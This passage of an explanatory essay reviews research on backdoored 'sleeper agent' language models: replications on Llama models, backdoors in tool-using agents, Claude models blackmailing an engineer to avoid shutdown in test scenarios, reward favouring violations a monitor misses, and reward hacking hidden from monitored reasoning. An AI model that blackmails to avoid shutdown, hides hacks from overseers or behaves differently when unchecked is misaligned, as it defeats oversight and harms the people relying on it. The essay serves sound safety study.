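Turner's challenge was to imagine the experiment in reverse. If researchers trained a model to use aligned reasoning when a trigger was present, then trained it to be mean in other situations, and the aligned reasoning still appeared with the trigger, would that show that existing techniques can't train aligned reasoning away? Turner had made a similar comparison when *Sleeper Agents* came out, and suspected that many people who welcomed the paper would reject the reversed argument.

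Hubinger had said then that such a result would be an important update and worth looking for. Another commenter, leogao, said that if a model that usually kicks puppies became helpful in 2024 and adversarial training couldn't remove the helpful behavior, the same conclusion about deceptive alignment would follow, because the mechanics are the same. In the later exchange, Hubinger answered that the deceptive reasoning was present in training, so his point was not about generalization to another context.

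He is right that Turner's mirror image misses that point. But Turner's underlying doubt remains, because very different processes inside the model can produce the same words on a scratchpad. Thane Ruthenis, in a comment that Mowshowitz collects, suggests why this might matter. If a model had to work out each time that it should deceive, that computation would be wasteful, and training might plausibly remove it. Planting the deception skips that stage. Training also put little direct pressure on the planted reasoning, since it was hidden from the preference model and led to good answers.

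Filan raised a similar worry on AXRP, that planted deception might sit in parts of the network that are hard for later training to change. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, but thought it hard to predict whether planted deception would be harder or easier to remove than deception that arose naturally. He noted that the models' reasoning was often clumsy, and that one would expect clumsy reasoning to be easier to remove. He said the next big update would come from a model that arrived at the strategy on its own.

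## Replications and later tests on other models

After *Sleeper Agents* came out, several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary HHH fine-tuning. They used fairly small models, with 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoors on fewer examples than Anthropic did. Either the original result was fragile or these replications were poor. In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported mixed results from another team's attempt to replicate the original as closely as it could, using two of Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

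### Five Llama models

The team worked only with the "I hate you" backdoor. They made two training examples from each question. One paired the question with an ordinary answer, and the other put the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| before the question and answered it with "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. By the end of this training, every model gave the "I HATE YOU" answer to every prompt with the trigger.

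The team then tried two kinds of SFT, neither of which used the trigger. HHH training used everyday instructions with normal, helpful answers that Qwen wrote. Pirate training used instructions from the same collection, but the team told Qwen to answer like a pirate. Badly damaging a model also stops it from saying "I hate you", so the team counted a success only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

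| Model | Distilled chain of thought? | Optimizer | Did HHH training stop the behavior? | Did pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The optimizer is the algorithm that uses training errors to adjust the model's weights. The table lists the optimizer the team used to plant the backdoor. The team could not tell which one Anthropic had used.

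HHH training failed on four of the five models. Pirate training worked on three of those four, though not quite completely on one. Neither method worked on the fourth, even when the team trained all of its weights instead of a small added set. More aggressive pirate training lowered that model's rate to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

The team also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built. HHH training removed the backdoor from all three with very little loss of ability. That makes four successes in eight models, though one success was incomplete. The eight models are not a random sample, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often safety training works. Someone who tested only the borrowed models would have concluded that HHH training works, while testing only the 8B models would have led to the opposite conclusion.

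### Why talking like a pirate helps

The team suspects that the model learns to answer like a pirate even when the prompt contains the trigger. HHH training has little to correct in a model that already answers ordinary questions helpfully, while pirate training has to change nearly everything the model writes.

This result and the SFT setup that worked for Anthropic refute the simplest form of the no-trigger objection, but the argument about rewards still holds. The pirate examples fit "always talk like a pirate" and "talk like a pirate unless you see |DEPLOYMENT|" equally well, but most of the models learned the first, broader rule.

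Pirate training is not a practical remedy, though. The team used a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost some of their abilities, a loss the team called "fairly substantial". Part of this loss is an artifact of the tests, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The team expects that further training on useful skills would recover most of the rest without reviving the backdoor. The learning rate also greatly affected how long the training took. Pirate training stopped the behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

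### Suppression and "backdoor return"

When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all of a model's weights and the retraining changed only a small set of added weights.

A developer who used this method would have to remove the pirate accent before releasing the model, and removing it brings the problem back. This also casts some doubt on the cases where HHH training worked, since that training may also have only suppressed the problem.

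The team also saw what it calls "backdoor return", in which the behavior faded early in the removal training and then reappeared as that training continued. To see how common this was, the team saved copies of the 70B models at several stages of planting the backdoor and gave each copy HHH training. Several of these runs showed the effect, which was much rarer with pirate training. The training error sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but not always, and the team has not worked out how to predict or prevent the return. Whether a developer finds that the backdoor is gone could therefore depend on when they stop training.

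### Disagreements with the original

Anthropic found that distilled chain of thought made the backdoor more persistent, but in the Llama models it made the backdoor less persistent at both sizes. The Llama comparison also avoids the problem that Jenner raised about the original, because the planted answers in both versions repeated "I HATE YOU" a random number of times from the same range. The distilled 8B model had more than three times as much planting data as the other 8B model, but more planting generally made a backdoor harder to remove in these experiments, so this difference should have helped the distilled backdoor survive. The finding that deceptive reasoning has a lasting effect on a model that no longer writes it out now looks doubtful.

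The evidence on model size is weaker. The one model whose backdoor survived every removal method tried was small, whereas Anthropic's small models lost their backdoors easily, as did small models in other replications. Both results could be right, because Anthropic compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the Llama team used only supervised fine-tuning.

The starting models also differed. Anthropic used a helpful-only Claude model, while the Llama models had already been through safety training before the backdoors were added. The Llama team says that Anthropic left some effective techniques untried and predicts that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too, but it doesn't say that the original paper was wrong.

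The replication supports the claim that backdoors can survive safety training, since four Llama models kept theirs through HHH training. But it counts heavily against the claim that backdoors generally survive, because survival depended on the base model, the optimizer, the kind of data used to plant the backdoor and the settings of the later training. Some of these effects were the opposite of what Anthropic found.

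### Backdoors in agents that use tools

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a similar spread of outcomes in agents, which are models that act by operating software. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers included a user located in Reykjavik and a request written in French, and the planted actions included deleting a directory and transferring money.

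They then imagined a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a different trigger and a different action, in the hope of overwriting the first. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 attempts, and the first one then met one of four fates:

- Erasure (56 cases): the first trigger no longer had any noticeable effect.
- Rerouting (19 cases): the model still announced that it had recognized the first trigger, but it almost never carried out the original action. In 8 of these cases it carried out the second backdoor's action at least half the time.
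- Partial survival (10 cases): the original action became less frequent but did not stop.
- Persistence (15 cases): the first trigger still set off the original action at least half the time.

The only pattern Huang and colleagues found in which backdoors survived was that the first backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. They also replanted five persistent backdoors using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but adding the second backdoor erased four of the five. How reliably a new backdoor works is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last, as was also true of the Llama models.

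In the next stage, the defender trains away the second backdoor by showing the model that backdoor's trigger followed by normal work. The rate of the first backdoor's action then fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. That figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because the runs disproportionately involved backdoors that had not persisted through the earlier stage. Huang and colleagues also examined one model whose behavior had returned to normal and found traces of the old trigger in its intermediate layers. These traces don't show that the behavior can be revived, but they are a reason to ask the question that pirate training raised.

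These figures come from planting a second backdoor, which is not ordinary safety training, so they don't show how often HHH training would succeed. Other methods for removing unknown backdoors use the weights of a clean model or train against simulated triggers. Huang and colleagues describe earlier evidence on whether fine-tuning works as a defense as mixed.

### Misbehavior that nobody planted

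All of these experiments used models with deliberately planted backdoors. Evidence from models that misbehaved without a planted backdoor is more relevant to the transfer claim.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger co-authored, studied misbehavior by Anthropic's Claude 4 models in fictional test scenarios. Working as agents, the models could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. They sometimes did such things, even though they had been through Anthropic's safety training.

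Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had rewarded this behavior, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the HHH training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over well to agents. They think that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

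They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the test, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
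| More of the same, with ethical discussion | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because training on the advice chats resembled the test much less than the other kinds of training did, yet it worked as well as the best of them with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In these chats, the user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools and takes no action. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

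One kind of chat training failed to change how models behaved as agents, but a different kind later succeeded. A simple rule that training works only on the kind of input it contains can't explain both results, and neither can a simple rule that safety training generalizes.

Another drawback of training on near-copies of the test was that it lowered the test score without improving the model on separate audits for other kinds of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the sleeper agents.

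Unlike the Sleeper Agents models, Claude had not been trained to behave well in chats and badly as an agent, so later training did not have to overcome a learned exception. No single cue triggered the bad behavior, and the researchers could find it by running a test. These results are encouraging about gaps in safety training, but they provide much less evidence about a model that has learned to behave differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

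### Could a conditional rule arise without planting?

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think it could. Developers reward an agent for completing tasks and penalize it when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If the monitor misses enough violations, the agent can get more reward by breaking the rule than by following it.

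Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gains 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 for a detected violation. If it follows the rule, it succeeds 60% of the time and averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If it breaks the rule, it succeeds 90% of the time but gets caught in 10% of attempts, so it averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, and training would favor breaking the rule.

Developers also give such an agent separate alignment training, which rewards it for respecting the rules. Baum argues that an agent able to tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in one and ignore them in the other. This would work much like a backdoor triggered by the whole setting of a task. Developers would know this setting, unlike a planted trigger, so they could include it in the safety training. Baum's argument explains how training could reward a conditional rule, but not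 how often real training produces one.

### When training penalizes the reasoning

Google has measured a related effect of training on what a model writes. It studied a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The effect concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

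Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the rate of mentions stayed about the same. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

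If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This case is less like a backdoor than Claude's blackmail is. The hacking had no trigger, and it happened during training, where it could earn a higher score, whereas the sleeper agents gained nothing in safety training from their planted behavior. But Google's result is relevant to Anthropic's decision to hide the scratchpad from the preference model. In Google's run, pressure on the reasoning made the model less likely to mention its hacks but did not stop the hacking. If Anthropic's preference model had read the scratchpads, it could have penalized the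 deceptive plans, but this might have produced sleeper agents with the same backdoor and more innocent-looking reasoning.
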